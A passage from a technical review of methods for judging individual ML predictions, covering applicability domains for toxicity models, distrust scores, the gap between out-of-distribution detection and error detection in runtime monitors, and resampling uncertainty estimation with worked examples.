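| NR-ER-LBD (binding site of that receptor) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| NR-AhR (aryl hydrocarbon receptor) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
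| SR-MMP (damage to mitochondria) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| SR-HSE (heat-shock response) | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Mean of all 11 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Only NR-ER-LBD improved at every step. Three endpoints did worse in the most similar quarter than in the most distant one. Most of the average gain comes from hERG and the two oestrogen endpoints, and the mean AUROC across the other eight rose by only 0.04.

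Some of this disorder is probably due to chance. The validation set, which was meant to be as large as the test set, contains 45 molecules that trigger the heat-shock response. If the test set has a similar number, each quarter contains about 11, and sampling alone would typically move the AUROC by about 0.08. This could explain all three reversals. It could also explain much of the steady rise for NR-ER-LBD, where each quarter has five or six active molecules by the same estimate.

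The Ames result is harder to attribute to chance. Each quarter should have about 110 mutagenic molecules and a sampling error of about 0.03, so a rise as large as the average one would probably have been visible. Strømme and colleagues suggest that even the most distant quarter resembles the training data because Ames is the largest and most diverse endpoint. But Ames is not the largest by their own counts, with 4,827 labelled training molecules to hERG's 8,918, and the AUROC for hERG still rose by 0.22. A more likely but untested explanation is that a small reactive group is often enough to cause mutations. A model that has learned to recognise such a group can detect it on an unfamiliar skeleton, while a fingerprint of the whole molecule mainly reflects the skeleton.

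Strømme and colleagues recommend using similarity to audit groups of predictions and as an extra warning on single molecules, but not as a "deterministic acceptance rule". The Matthews correlation coefficient scores yes-or-no predictions from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. If a laboratory accepted predictions only for the quarter of molecules most similar to the training data, the accepted predictions for NR-ER-LBD would have a coefficient of 0.78, compared with 0.00 for the most distant molecules, which it would reject. For SR-HSE, the accepted predictions would have a coefficient of −0.01, worse than the 0.31 for the most distant molecules. Even where the rule works, each coefficient summarizes predictions for hundreds of molecules.

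The similarity score may also be based on the wrong neighbours. Strømme and colleagues seem to have compared each test molecule with the whole training set, in which most molecules have no label for any given endpoint. The closest training molecule may therefore have no label for the endpoint being predicted, in which case the model learned nothing about that endpoint from it.

### When the neighbours disagree

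A molecule's toxicity can be hard to predict even when the training data contains many similar molecules, for example if half of them are toxic and half are not. In *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) combine a measure of how dense the training data is near the input with a measure of how much the labels vary there.

For density, they find the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training point and compare it with the same distance for every training point. In their example there are ten training points and k is 2. The new input's distance is 0.286, which is larger than the distance for nine of the ten, so its rank is 0.9. The user also supplies a guess at the share of outliers in the data, here 20%, and the uncertainty of that guess, here 10 points. The outlier probability is then

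P_outlier = Φ((0.9 − 0.8)/0.1) = Φ(1) = 0.84,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

They measure how mixed the neighbours' labels are by their entropy, which for two classes is 0 if all the neighbours have the same label and 1 if they are evenly split. If nine of ten neighbours share a label, the entropy is 0.47. The strong distrust score is the product of the two numbers, and is high only if the input is both isolated and in a region of mixed labels. The weak score is their sum minus their product, and is high if either is true. If the two numbers are 0.84 and 0.47, the strong score is 0.39 and the weak score is 0.92.

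One of their illustrations uses four points to show why they want both parts. One point lies among many training points with the same label, and the model gets it right. Another lies in an equally dense region where the labels are mixed, so the model should not be confident there. The last two are far from all the data, and the model gets one right and the other wrong. A density score correctly flags both as unfamiliar, but the model can still be right on unfamiliar inputs, as experiments with images also show.

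Shahbazi and Asudeh tested the scores on synthetic data and seven real data sets, including house prices, credit defaults and handwritten digits. Models generally did worse as the distrust scores rose. On one synthetic data set, performance was close to zero for strong scores between 0.5 and 0.6. The tests favour the method somewhat, because Shahbazi and Asudeh removed outliers from most of the real data sets before training and put them back for testing. The test sets therefore had more isolated points than a random sample would, and the training data contained nothing like them.

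The scores aren't probabilities of error, though they look like them. Changing the guessed share of outliers from 20% to the default 10% lowers the outlier probability in the example from 0.84 to 0.50, for the same data and input. Shahbazi and Asudeh also multiply the two parts as if they were independent, which they assert but don't show. A more basic limit is that the scores don't depend on the model. This is intentional, since Shahbazi and Asudeh want a warning label for the data set that applies to any model trained on it. But the reliability r(x) differs between models. A good model can draw the line correctly through a region of mixed labels, and a bad one can be wrong where all the neighbours agree. Applying the local-fit principle, which means checking how well the model itself does on the neighbours, would reveal the difference.

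### What should count as similar

All of these measures depend on how one describes the inputs. Adamczyk and Staniszewski (2026) present *Scikit-fingerprints*, a software library with more than 30 kinds of molecular fingerprint, and state that nobody can know in advance which is best for a given task. One popular kind can include or ignore chirality, the difference between a molecule and its mirror image. If it ignores chirality, the two forms have a Tanimoto similarity of 1, even when the body responds to them differently.

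Chemists call a pair of similar molecules with very different effects an activity cliff. Grasselli and colleagues point out that measures based only on the inputs don't account for how rough the target property is. A rough property needs more training examples in a region than a smooth one, so the same density can be enough for one endpoint and too low for another. A single similarity threshold for all 11 ToxLens endpoints would not account for this difference.

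Ideally, two molecules would count as similar if learning the label of one should change the prediction for the other. Comparing standard fingerprints only approximates this. ToxLens takes as input the graph of atoms and about 3,000 other features, so it can treat two molecules as similar even when their fingerprints barely overlap. Some methods instead compute similarity from the model's gradients, which ties the measure more closely to what the model has learned.

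### The cost of staying close to the data

People often use these models to find something new, but a domain test tends to reject the most interesting candidates. Pearce and Ibrahim (2025), in *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants*, generated new molecules that might have a smell and scored them with a model trained on 1,924 known molecules. Of the 18,992 candidates the model rated as almost certainly odorous, 93.0% were inside its domain at a Tanimoto threshold of 0.25, 68.5% at 0.35 and 55.7% at 0.40. The 0.25 threshold came from the spacing of the training molecules, and 0.35 was a round number between the other two.

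They also sorted the ring-containing candidates by how new their core structure was. With a threshold of 0.35, the filter kept 81.2% of those whose core appeared in the model's training set, but only 35.4% of those whose core appeared in none of the reference collections. It kept 33.0% of those whose core was missing from the training set but appeared in a separate catalogue of known odorants, even though these candidates are among the more credible discoveries.

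High confidence is no substitute for a domain test. The model had rated all 18,992 candidates above 0.99, including those outside its domain. The network that generated them, which had learned to imitate the model's scores, put the average probability of a smell at 0.82 inside the domain and 0.78 outside it. Pearce and Ibrahim conclude that a high probability does not make a prediction reliable, and that users must check the domain separately. They report no smell tests of the generated molecules, though, so the comparison doesn't show that the predictions outside the domain are worse. When they applied the model to 4,337 catalogued odorants it had never seen, it recognised 89.1% of them. (The catalogue contains only odorants, so this can't reveal false alarms.)

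Materials scientists face the same trade-off. In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) searched for materials with a very low or very high work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface. They trained their model on 58,332 calculated values. They then applied a kernel density test to about 11 million candidate surfaces, using the negative logarithm of the density to measure dissimilarity.

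They chose the cut-off based on errors on labelled data. The typical error grew with dissimilarity, and at 0.97 it reached about half the standard deviation of the work function, the most they would tolerate. This is a better basis for a threshold than a round number because it shows how much accuracy is lost at a given distance, at least on average and for data like those used to set it. About 95% of the candidate surfaces passed.

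But in a search for surfaces with high work functions, the test placed every training surface above 7 eV outside the domain. This caution is understandable because the model averages training values, which pulls its predictions for extreme cases towards the middle. When Meng and colleagues trained it only on surfaces between 2 and 10 eV, its average error was 1.87 eV on surfaces outside that range, compared with 0.12 eV on new materials in general. A user who discards everything outside the domain avoids such errors but may also discard the best materials.

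Predictions could also be unreliable for surfaces that passed the domain test. The model was trained on idealised surfaces, in which the atoms stay where they were when the crystal was cut. In one database, about 4,100 surfaces passed the test and had a predicted work function above 5.8 eV. After a simulation moved the surface atoms to more realistic positions, the model predicted values above that level for only 377 of them. The original surfaces were close enough to the training data, but their descriptions were wrong. This kind of error is why the OECD lists correct input separately from domain membership.

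A molecule can be novel and still resemble the model's training data, which leaves some room for discovery inside the domain. About a quarter of Pearce and Ibrahim's candidates were close to the model's training set but unlike anything in the two other collections they checked. For the rest, a low similarity score can be a reason to test the molecule experimentally instead of rejecting it. Grasselli and colleagues describe this use of uncertainty, known as active learning, in which researchers measure the cases the model is least certain about, add the results to the training data and retrain the model.

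## A perfect detector of unfamiliar images that misses errors

A molecule's similarity to the training data is only a loose guide to whether a toxicity prediction is right. One possible reason is that the similarity measures are poor. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much a perfect measure would help by simulating a flawless detector of unfamiliar images and counting how many of a classifier's errors it caught.

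A detector of unfamiliar images is a kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks a neural network in use and rejects unsafe answers. Researchers often judge monitors by how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Guérin and colleagues argue that safety depends instead on detecting the network's wrong answers, wherever the input comes from. The data alone determine whether an input is out of distribution, but whether an answer is wrong also depends on the network.

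### What the flawless detector missed

The experiment used three standard collections of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show animals and objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. The test images from each collection counted as familiar. Guérin and colleagues paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets:

- Three contained only classes the network had never learned, such as house numbers for a network trained on animals and vehicles.
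- Three contained familiar images made brighter, blurrier or more pixelated, which is covariate shift.
- Three contained adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make the network fail.

This gave 27 pairings, and two network designs (DenseNet and ResNet) made 54 tests.

The experimenters knew which set each image came from, so they simulated a perfect detector by rejecting every unfamiliar image and accepting every familiar one. They then compared these decisions with the network's errors. Recall is the share of errors that the detector rejected, and precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong.

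For new classes, precision was always 1, because a network can't correctly classify an image when it has no label for the image's class. But the median recall over the 18 tests was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower still for covariate shift and adversarial images. Precision also dropped considerably for these images, because the detector rejected many that the network had classified correctly.

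A perfect detector of unfamiliar images still misses the network's mistakes on familiar ones. One of the networks correctly classifies 93.7% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the detector accepts the other 630, which are errors. If a test adds 10,000 images of new classes, the detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If it adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. A recall of 0.93 therefore depends heavily on the number of unfamiliar images in the benchmark, and a perfect detector could miss most errors where new classes are rare.

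### No line where "unfamiliar" begins

Guérin and colleagues also made the CIFAR-10 images progressively brighter and measured the same network's accuracy. The last two columns below show how a perfect detector would perform on an equal mix of original and brightened images, if every brightened image counts as out of distribution.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Errors caught | Rejected answers that were wrong |
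|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a factor of 2, the network still classifies four out of five images correctly, and it is unclear whether these images should count as out of distribution. At a factor of 4, it is hard to tell whether one of the example pictures still shows a dog. The convex hull of the training images doesn't resolve the question either, because ordinary test images lie outside it, as new molecules with many descriptors usually do. Only the training images are therefore clearly in distribution.

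One could instead call a set of images out of distribution when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition unambiguous once the level is fixed. But it applies to a whole set of images, not to a single one.

Even with an agreed line between familiar and unfamiliar images, a perfect detector would misjudge which answers to trust in two ways. It would accept the network's wrong label for one unaltered photo of a frog because the photo is familiar, which is a safety problem. It would also reject the network's correct label for a cat at four times the original brightness, which makes the system less useful. Hospitals face both problems. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that every scan from a new hospital is technically out of distribution,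 though a model may outline organs badly on only some of them. The model can also fail on scans from its own hospital.

### The best monitor depends on the task

A proxy task could still be useful if it ranked real monitors correctly. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors. One used the network's confidence, and another used its "energy", a score that combines the raw outputs for all classes. Two more computed the same scores after clipping unusually large internal signals, a technique called ReAct. The Mahalanobis monitor measured how far an image's internal signals lay from the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for spread in the same way as leverage. Outside-the-Box fitted the smallest boxes that contained the training images' signals and rejected any image whose signals fell outside them.

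The rankings differed between the tasks. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for out-of-distribution images. The benefit of clipping was also easier to see in error detection. (The comparison flatters five of the monitors, whose thresholds were the best possible in hindsight. Outside-the-Box doesn't need one.)

Choosing error detection as the goal also suggests building monitors without the training images that the model misclassifies. A ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and many of these were outliers that stretched the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, a small gain but consistent across the tests, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

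Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) showed in *ImageNet-OOD* how a monitor can improve at one task and get worse at the other. They used networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and hand-picked 31,807 photos from 637 other classes. They tested nine scores on 13 networks. AUROC here is the chance that an image the monitor should accept scores higher than one it should reject.

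| Score | New classes | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Max-Logit (the highest raw output) | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.657 |

Max-Logit is slightly better than confidence at detecting new classes and clearly worse at detecting errors. Both tasks require it to reject new-class photos, which it ranks about the same as confidence does, but it gives higher scores to familiar photos that the network gets wrong. This helps new-class detection, where familiar photos should score high, and hurts error detection, where wrong predictions should score low. Confidence was the best error detector in all five of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, including three with covariate shift. ReAct did poorly in their tests but helped in Guérin and colleagues' tests on smaller images, so its value seems to depend on the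 network and the data.

### What the detectors measure instead

Guérin and colleagues assumed a perfect detector to show that it would not be enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual methods can't produce one. These methods use a classifier trained only to tell the familiar classes apart. They measure either how unusual the classifier's internal signals (its features) are for the input or how uncertain its predicted label is. Neither quantity is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

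Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. A Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Trying to detect errors instead doesn't avoid this problem, because every answer to a dog is wrong and a score computed from the same features has little information to distinguish those answers from correct ones.

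Confidence has different weaknesses as a measure of unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet photos contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is unsure which label to give even though the photos are familiar. Confidence and similar scores separated these photos from new-class ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. But for error detection, a low score on a photo with several plausible labels is often appropriate, because the classifier can easily pick the wrong one. This part of the critique supports Guérin and colleagues, because it shows that confidence can be bad at measuring unfamiliarity and still be useful for finding errors.

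*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the missing features. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to diagnose a disease. The paper proves that an idealised form of training, which keeps only what is useful for the labels, leads to

I(x_d; z) = 0,

where x_d is the information about the domain, z is the classifier's features, and I is the mutual information between them, which is zero when one reveals nothing about the other. Such a classifier could not notice that an input isn't an X-ray at all. In practice the loss is usually partial.

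Larger models retain more of this information, but progress is slow. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on the hard new-class photos was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1.0. They call this gap irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. Ordinary detectors did worse because they couldn't identify which features would matter.

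*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap in 19 settings. A linear classifier trained with labels for the unfamiliar inputs separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. The study began with a puzzling AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, which is worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class was office memos, but the training data also contained memos, so the detector was correct to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

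Replacing the classifier with a model of the training data's density does not guarantee the best detection of unfamiliar inputs, even if the density model is perfect. Li, Lu and colleagues give a counterexample in which familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones come from a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model scores each number by how close it is to 0, and ranks a familiar number above an unfamiliar one 86% of the time. Ranking lower numbers as more familiar does so 92% of the time, because it doesn't penalise familiar numbers far below 0. However, choosing that rule requires knowing that the unfamiliar numbers tend to be higher.

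Developers can supply such knowledge by training the classifier to assign low confidence to examples of unfamiliar images. In tests by Li, Lu and colleagues, this often helped but cut accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. They conclude that developers must decide whether a model should handle a shift or flag it.

### When no answer could be right

Much of the research on out-of-distribution detection aims to flag inputs from unknown classes, not altered images of known ones, such as a brightened photo of a cat. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that, for most tasks, "out of distribution" should mean that the correct label is outside the known classes. The model shouldn't answer such an input. Any answer would be wrong, so detecting the input also detects the error, and rejecting it loses no correct answers. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution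 Detection* (2022) adds that treating altered images of known classes as out of distribution contradicts the aim of building models that generalise.

This is a good defence of the task. The flawless detector made no unnecessary rejections in the new-class tests, and another method could look for the errors on familiar images. But the boundary isn't quite as clear as the definition suggests. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a covariate shift can make the classification task ill-posed even when the classes stay the same. The brightest dog picture may be an example, and rejecting it makes sense if nobody could tell what it shows.

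Existing detectors also fall well short of the definition. Yang and colleagues mixed sketches of known objects with photos of unknown ones, and all nine scores had an AUROC between 0.26 and 0.46. The scores tended to rate the sketches as less familiar than the photos, even though the network might have named the sketches correctly and could not have named the photos. When an image of an ostrich was zoomed in, the network still recognised the bird with 98% confidence. But a detector called ViM rated the zoomed version more familiar than only 62% of the new-class photos, down from 99% for the original. *TrustLoRA* (2025) likewise finds that models have difficulty telling known classes from new ones once the known ones have shifted.

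### Running both checks

Several recent systems answer an input only if it passes both a familiarity check and a confidence check. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a classifier of brain recordings was 80.5% accurate on familiar data and 67.5% accurate when the test included recordings with an altered sampling rate. A dedicated detector of unfamiliar recordings kept accuracy near 81% in both conditions. The confidence check alone rejected more than 10% of the mixed recordings but barely improved accuracy. Using both checks gave the best accuracy in both conditions.

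The gain is smaller when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) paired confidence with many detectors on CIFAR-100. It measured the results by F1 score, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and answers correctly. The best pairing raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 when the unfamiliar images were very different, and from 67.4 to 67.7 when they were similar. These figures use the best thresholds for the test data, so adding a second check could not lower F1. In a fairer trial, with thresholds chosen on other data, F1 rose from 24.4 with confidence alone to 26.0 with a detector added.

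Three researchers from the flawless-detector experiment later worked on *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which also treats the two kinds of check as complementary. The paper tests both on a network that locates the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft. The input monitor rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training data. The model monitor draws boxes around the network's outputs on training images, leaving out incorrect outputs as the earlier work recommended.

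The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 unaltered test images. The first two monitors and a third that checks the aircraft's position and angle together caught about half of these errors. But they also rejected 39% of the correct answers, so the error rate among accepted images fell only to 17.7%.

Dario and colleagues then added fog, noise and other corruptions. The table compares the share of images each monitor rejected with the share of the network's errors it caught. The two shares would be about equal for a monitor that rejected images at random.

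| Images | Network wrong | Input monitor: rejected | Input monitor: errors caught | Model monitor: rejected | Model monitor: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 76% | 14% | 22% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 12% |
| Medium noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 18% | 6% |

The model monitor did better than chance on unaltered and foggy images, but worse than chance on noisy ones. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the input monitor first. They accept that it rejects many images because such corruptions are rare, but they consider the overall loss of correct answers too high for safety-critical use.

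The input monitor caught nearly all errors under heavy corruption because it rejected nearly all images. Across the unaltered images and all 15 corrupted sets, the share of errors it caught never exceeded the share of images it rejected by more than four percentage points. It can warn a pilot that conditions are unusual, but among images taken in the same conditions, it is hardly better than chance at picking out the network's errors.

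## Auditing a prediction by simulating other training sets

The runway monitors checked whether an image or the network's output looked normal, but not how much that output depended on the particular training sample. Training the network on another sample of the same kind of data would have changed some of its answers a lot and others barely at all. Schulam and Saria proposed resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE) to estimate the size of this change for each prediction. RUE works on an already trained model and requires its parameters and training data, but no data from the target domain.

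### A shortcut to the bootstrap

The bootstrap is a standard statistical technique that imitates collecting new data. From a training set of n examples, one draws n examples at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some examples appear more than once in the new sample and others not at all. One trains a new model on this sample and repeats the process, say, a hundred times. If the models give similar predictions for an input, the prediction depends little on which examples happened to be in the training set. The drawback is having to train a hundred models.

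RUE trains none of them. It estimates the parameters that each retrained model would have had:

θ* ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹L(w* − w₀)

- θ̂ is the list of the model's fitted parameters, and θ* is the estimate of what they would be after retraining on the new sample.
- w* lists how often each training example appears in the new sample. w₀ is a list of ones, because the original training set contains each example once.
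- L is a table with one column per training example. The column holds the gradient of the loss on that example, which is how fast the model's error there changes as each parameter changes.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from θ̂.

At θ̂ the gradients of the training examples sum to zero. Counting some examples twice and leaving others out changes the sum by L(w* − w₀). Moving the parameters by a small amount d changes it by about Hd. The sum returns to zero when the two changes cancel, so d = −H⁻¹L(w* − w₀).

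For example, suppose we fit the line y = θx to the points (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9) and (3, 3.0) by minimising half the squared error. The best slope is 13.9/14 = 0.993, and H is 1² + 2² + 3² = 14. If a new sample contains the second point twice, the third once and the first not at all, the shortcut gives a slope of 0.973, and refitting gives 0.976.

The full algorithm has six steps:

1. Compute the gradients L and the Hessian H at the fitted parameters.
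2. Add a constant to the diagonal of H if necessary, so that it has an inverse. Schulam and Saria chose a constant that raised the smallest eigenvalue to at least 1.
3. Compute H⁻¹L and store it.
4. Draw n training examples with replacement and count them to get w*.
5. Use the shortcut to get θ*, and predict the output for the new input x with these parameters.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times. The standard deviation of the predictions for x is its uncertainty score.

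Only steps 4 to 6 involve resampling, and they take little compute. The Hessian takes much more, since for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Schulam and Saria point to approximations that avoid storing it, but they tested only networks with one hidden layer of 50 units.

### Residuals weighted by similarity

With many training examples, one can approximate the score without drawing any samples. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the prediction at x, which is how fast the prediction changes as each parameter changes. Moving the parameters from θ̂ to θ* then changes the prediction by about ∇f(x)ᵀ(θ* − θ̂). The counts in w* are almost independent of each other and each has a variance of about 1, so the variance of the prediction is about

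σ²(x) ≈ ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ L Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(x).

For squared error, the column of L for example i is rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where the residual rᵢ is the model's prediction for that example minus its label. Substituting this gives a sum over the training examples:

σ²(x) ≈ Σ rᵢ² k(x, xᵢ), with k(x, xᵢ) = [∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(xᵢ)]².

Each training example contributes its squared residual, weighted by k, which Schulam and Saria interpret as the similarity between the training input and the test input. It is high when a parameter change that alters the prediction for one input also alters the prediction for the other. Inputs can be similar in this sense without being close together. In a simulated example with one input variable, some training points had similar gradients even though other points lay between them.

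In the three-point example ∇f(x) is just x, so the similarity between a training input xᵢ and x = 3 is (3xᵢ/14)².

| Training point | Residual | Squared residual | Similarity to x = 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1) | −0.107 | 0.01148 | 0.046 | 0.00053 |
| (2, 1.9) | 0.086 | 0.00735 | 0.184 | 0.00135 |
| (3, 3.0) | −0.021 | 0.00046 | 0.413 | 0.00019 |

The products add up to 0.00207, and the score at x = 3 is the square root of this, 0.045.

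The formula includes the local-fit principle, because the score is lower if the model does well on similar training inputs. If every residual doubles, so does the score. The formula also includes a form of the density principle, because more training data near the input lowers the score. If the training set contained ten copies of each point, the residuals would be the same, but H would be 140 instead of 14 and the score at x = 3 would fall to 0.014.

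An older method, the Laplace approximation, uses only the density principle. It treats the parameters as uncertain, with a spread given by H⁻¹, so the variance of the prediction is ∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(x). For a linear model with squared error, this variance is the leverage that chemists use to measure distance from the training data. At x = 3 it is 9/14, or about 0.64, however well the line fits the three points.

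However, relying on the residuals can make the RUE score too low. If the three points were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), all the residuals would be zero, and so would the score for every input, however far from those points. Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, and their training residuals are then of little use for estimating their errors on new inputs.

RUE can also miss a feature that is absent from the training data. Suppose a linear model has a parameter for a symptom that no training patient had. Every resampled training set also lacks the symptom, so resampling never changes this parameter, and RUE gives a new patient with the symptom the same score as an otherwise identical patient without it. The Laplace score would be higher for the patient with the symptom. RUE's version of the density principle therefore covers only the kinds of variation that the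 training data contain.

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, look for exactly the kinds of change that resampling leaves out. They find the directions in which the parameters can move with almost no effect on the training loss, and measure how strongly such moves would affect the prediction for a new input. The new symptom would give a high score here. (Another option is to search for a rival classifier that fits the training data equally well but gives a different answer.)

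### When every fit has the wrong shape

At x = 30, the line through the three points predicts 29.8. The RUE score there is 0.45, ten times the score at x = 3. If the true curve follows the line up to x = 3 and then levels off at 3, the prediction is wrong by 26.8, about 59 times the score.

Even without the shortcut, the standard deviation is far too small. Refitting the line to all 27 possible draws of three points with replacement gives a standard deviation of 0.79 at x = 30, compared with the shortcut's 0.45. The predictions range from 28.5 to 33. Every refit is a straight line through the origin, and no such line comes close to all three points and also passes near 3 at x = 30. RUE measures the variation between fits of the same form, so it does not detect that the form itself is wrong.

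The score is still useful for ranking here, because x = 30 gets a higher score than any input near the training data. But a user who read it as an error bar would expect the prediction to be off by about half a unit. Schulam and Saria's simulated example also has a curve that levels off, but they fitted it with a model of the correct form, so the problem did not arise.

### Error detection on random splits

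Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight standard regression data sets, including house prices, concrete strength, power plant output and red wine quality. They randomly split each data set twenty times and trained a small network on each split. For the larger data sets they used only about 600 training examples, because uncertainty scores are most useful when data are scarce. They counted a prediction as wrong if it missed the true value by more than a set tolerance, and repeated the test with many tolerances.

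RUE had the highest AUROC for most data sets and tolerances when compared with three other scores: the Laplace approximation, a kernel density estimate of the training inputs, and a version of RUE that needs less computation because it replaces the Hessian with a single ordinary training step. However, the performance of every score depended heavily on the data. RUE separated right from wrong predictions well at every tolerance on the energy-efficiency data, but all four scores had an AUROC below 0.56 on the power-plant data, not much better than guessing. This may be because the power-plant errors come mostly from noise that is about the same for every input, in which case no score could rank them.

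In a second experiment, Schulam and Saria turned the scores into a probability distribution for each prediction and compared methods by negative log likelihood, which is lower when the distribution gives the true value more probability. RUE was clearly better than Laplace on most data sets (2.54 against 4.12 on house prices, for example). Deep ensembles, which combine several networks trained from different starting points, scored better than RUE on all eight data sets. The gap was small for wine quality (0.93 against 1.01) but large for the yacht data (1.18 against 3.02). The comparison with ensembles is rough, though, because the ensemble figures come from an earlier paper and Schulam and Saria did not tune their networks for each data set.

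The paper gives distribution shift as a reason for auditing predictions, but none of its experiments includes one. In a random split, few test inputs are unfamiliar, which puts the density estimate at a disadvantage, and cases like the new symptom rarely occur. The results are good evidence that residuals help find errors within one population, but they don't show that RUE would still beat the simpler scores in a new population.

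Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) later applied RUE to a neural network with 1,675 parameters in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*. They trained the network to sort the quantum states of a chain of particles into two phases. It mislabelled some states near the transition between the phases, and those states had the highest RUE scores. But they don't compare RUE with the network's confidence on this task, and confidence also tends to drop near a boundary between classes. For scrambled inputs, a more drastic shift, they used local ensembles instead. Every scrambled input stood out clearly from its neighbours, including some on which the network seemed as confident as usual.

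Saria's group later tested a different method of error detection under an artificial covariate shift. In *JAWS*, Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) retrain a model many times, leaving out one example each time, and weight the errors on the omitted examples by the density ratio between target and source. The weighted errors ranked predictions about as well as unweighted ones on most data sets, and somewhat better on the wine data. Prinster and colleagues describe the possible benefit as marginal, even though the experiments used the exact density ratios, which a real user would have to estimate.

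### Two direct checks on deaths in intensive care

*Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) also applies the density and local-fit principles, but directly, without gradients or a Hessian. Its method accepts a prediction only if the results of two checks both reach a threshold. The density check records the border values of each feature in the training data and counts the features on which the new patient falls outside them. The local-fit check finds the training patients most similar to the new one and calculates how often the model is right about them. The method works with any classifier, which Nicora and colleagues consider essential because a classifier's own estimate of its reliability may be poor. It measures similarity by the distance between patients' recorded features, whereas RUE measures it through the model.

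The first test used simulated data in which one of two classes had shifted, and compared the two checks with an uncertainty score based on how the trees in a random forest vote. The forest's AUROC for telling the classes apart was 0.86 on predictions that passed both checks and 0.64 on the rest. The uncertainty score barely separated good predictions from bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 on those it accepted and 0.72 on the rest. It accepted most of the shifted points that the forest got wrong.

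The second test used records from MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive-care patients. A random forest trained only on men predicted which of 3,166 patients, about 72% of them women, would die in hospital. The two checks accepted 1,424 of its predictions, or 45%, and all were correct.

That is an impressive result, but the forest was a poor model. It identified only 31 of the 478 deaths and was right about 2,689 patients, one more than if it had predicted survival for everyone. Only 8 of the 1,424 accepted patients (0.6%) died, compared with 15% of the whole test set. The local-fit check probably explains this. A model that nearly always predicts survival is accurate wherever nearly everyone survives, so the check accepts patients whose nearest neighbours survived. Doctors could use the method to identify low-risk patients, but it gave a trusted answer for fewer than 2% of those who died.

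(The published counts also leave ten missed deaths out of both the accepted and the rejected group, probably because of a typing error. If all ten belonged to the accepted group, its error rate would be 0.7% instead of zero.)

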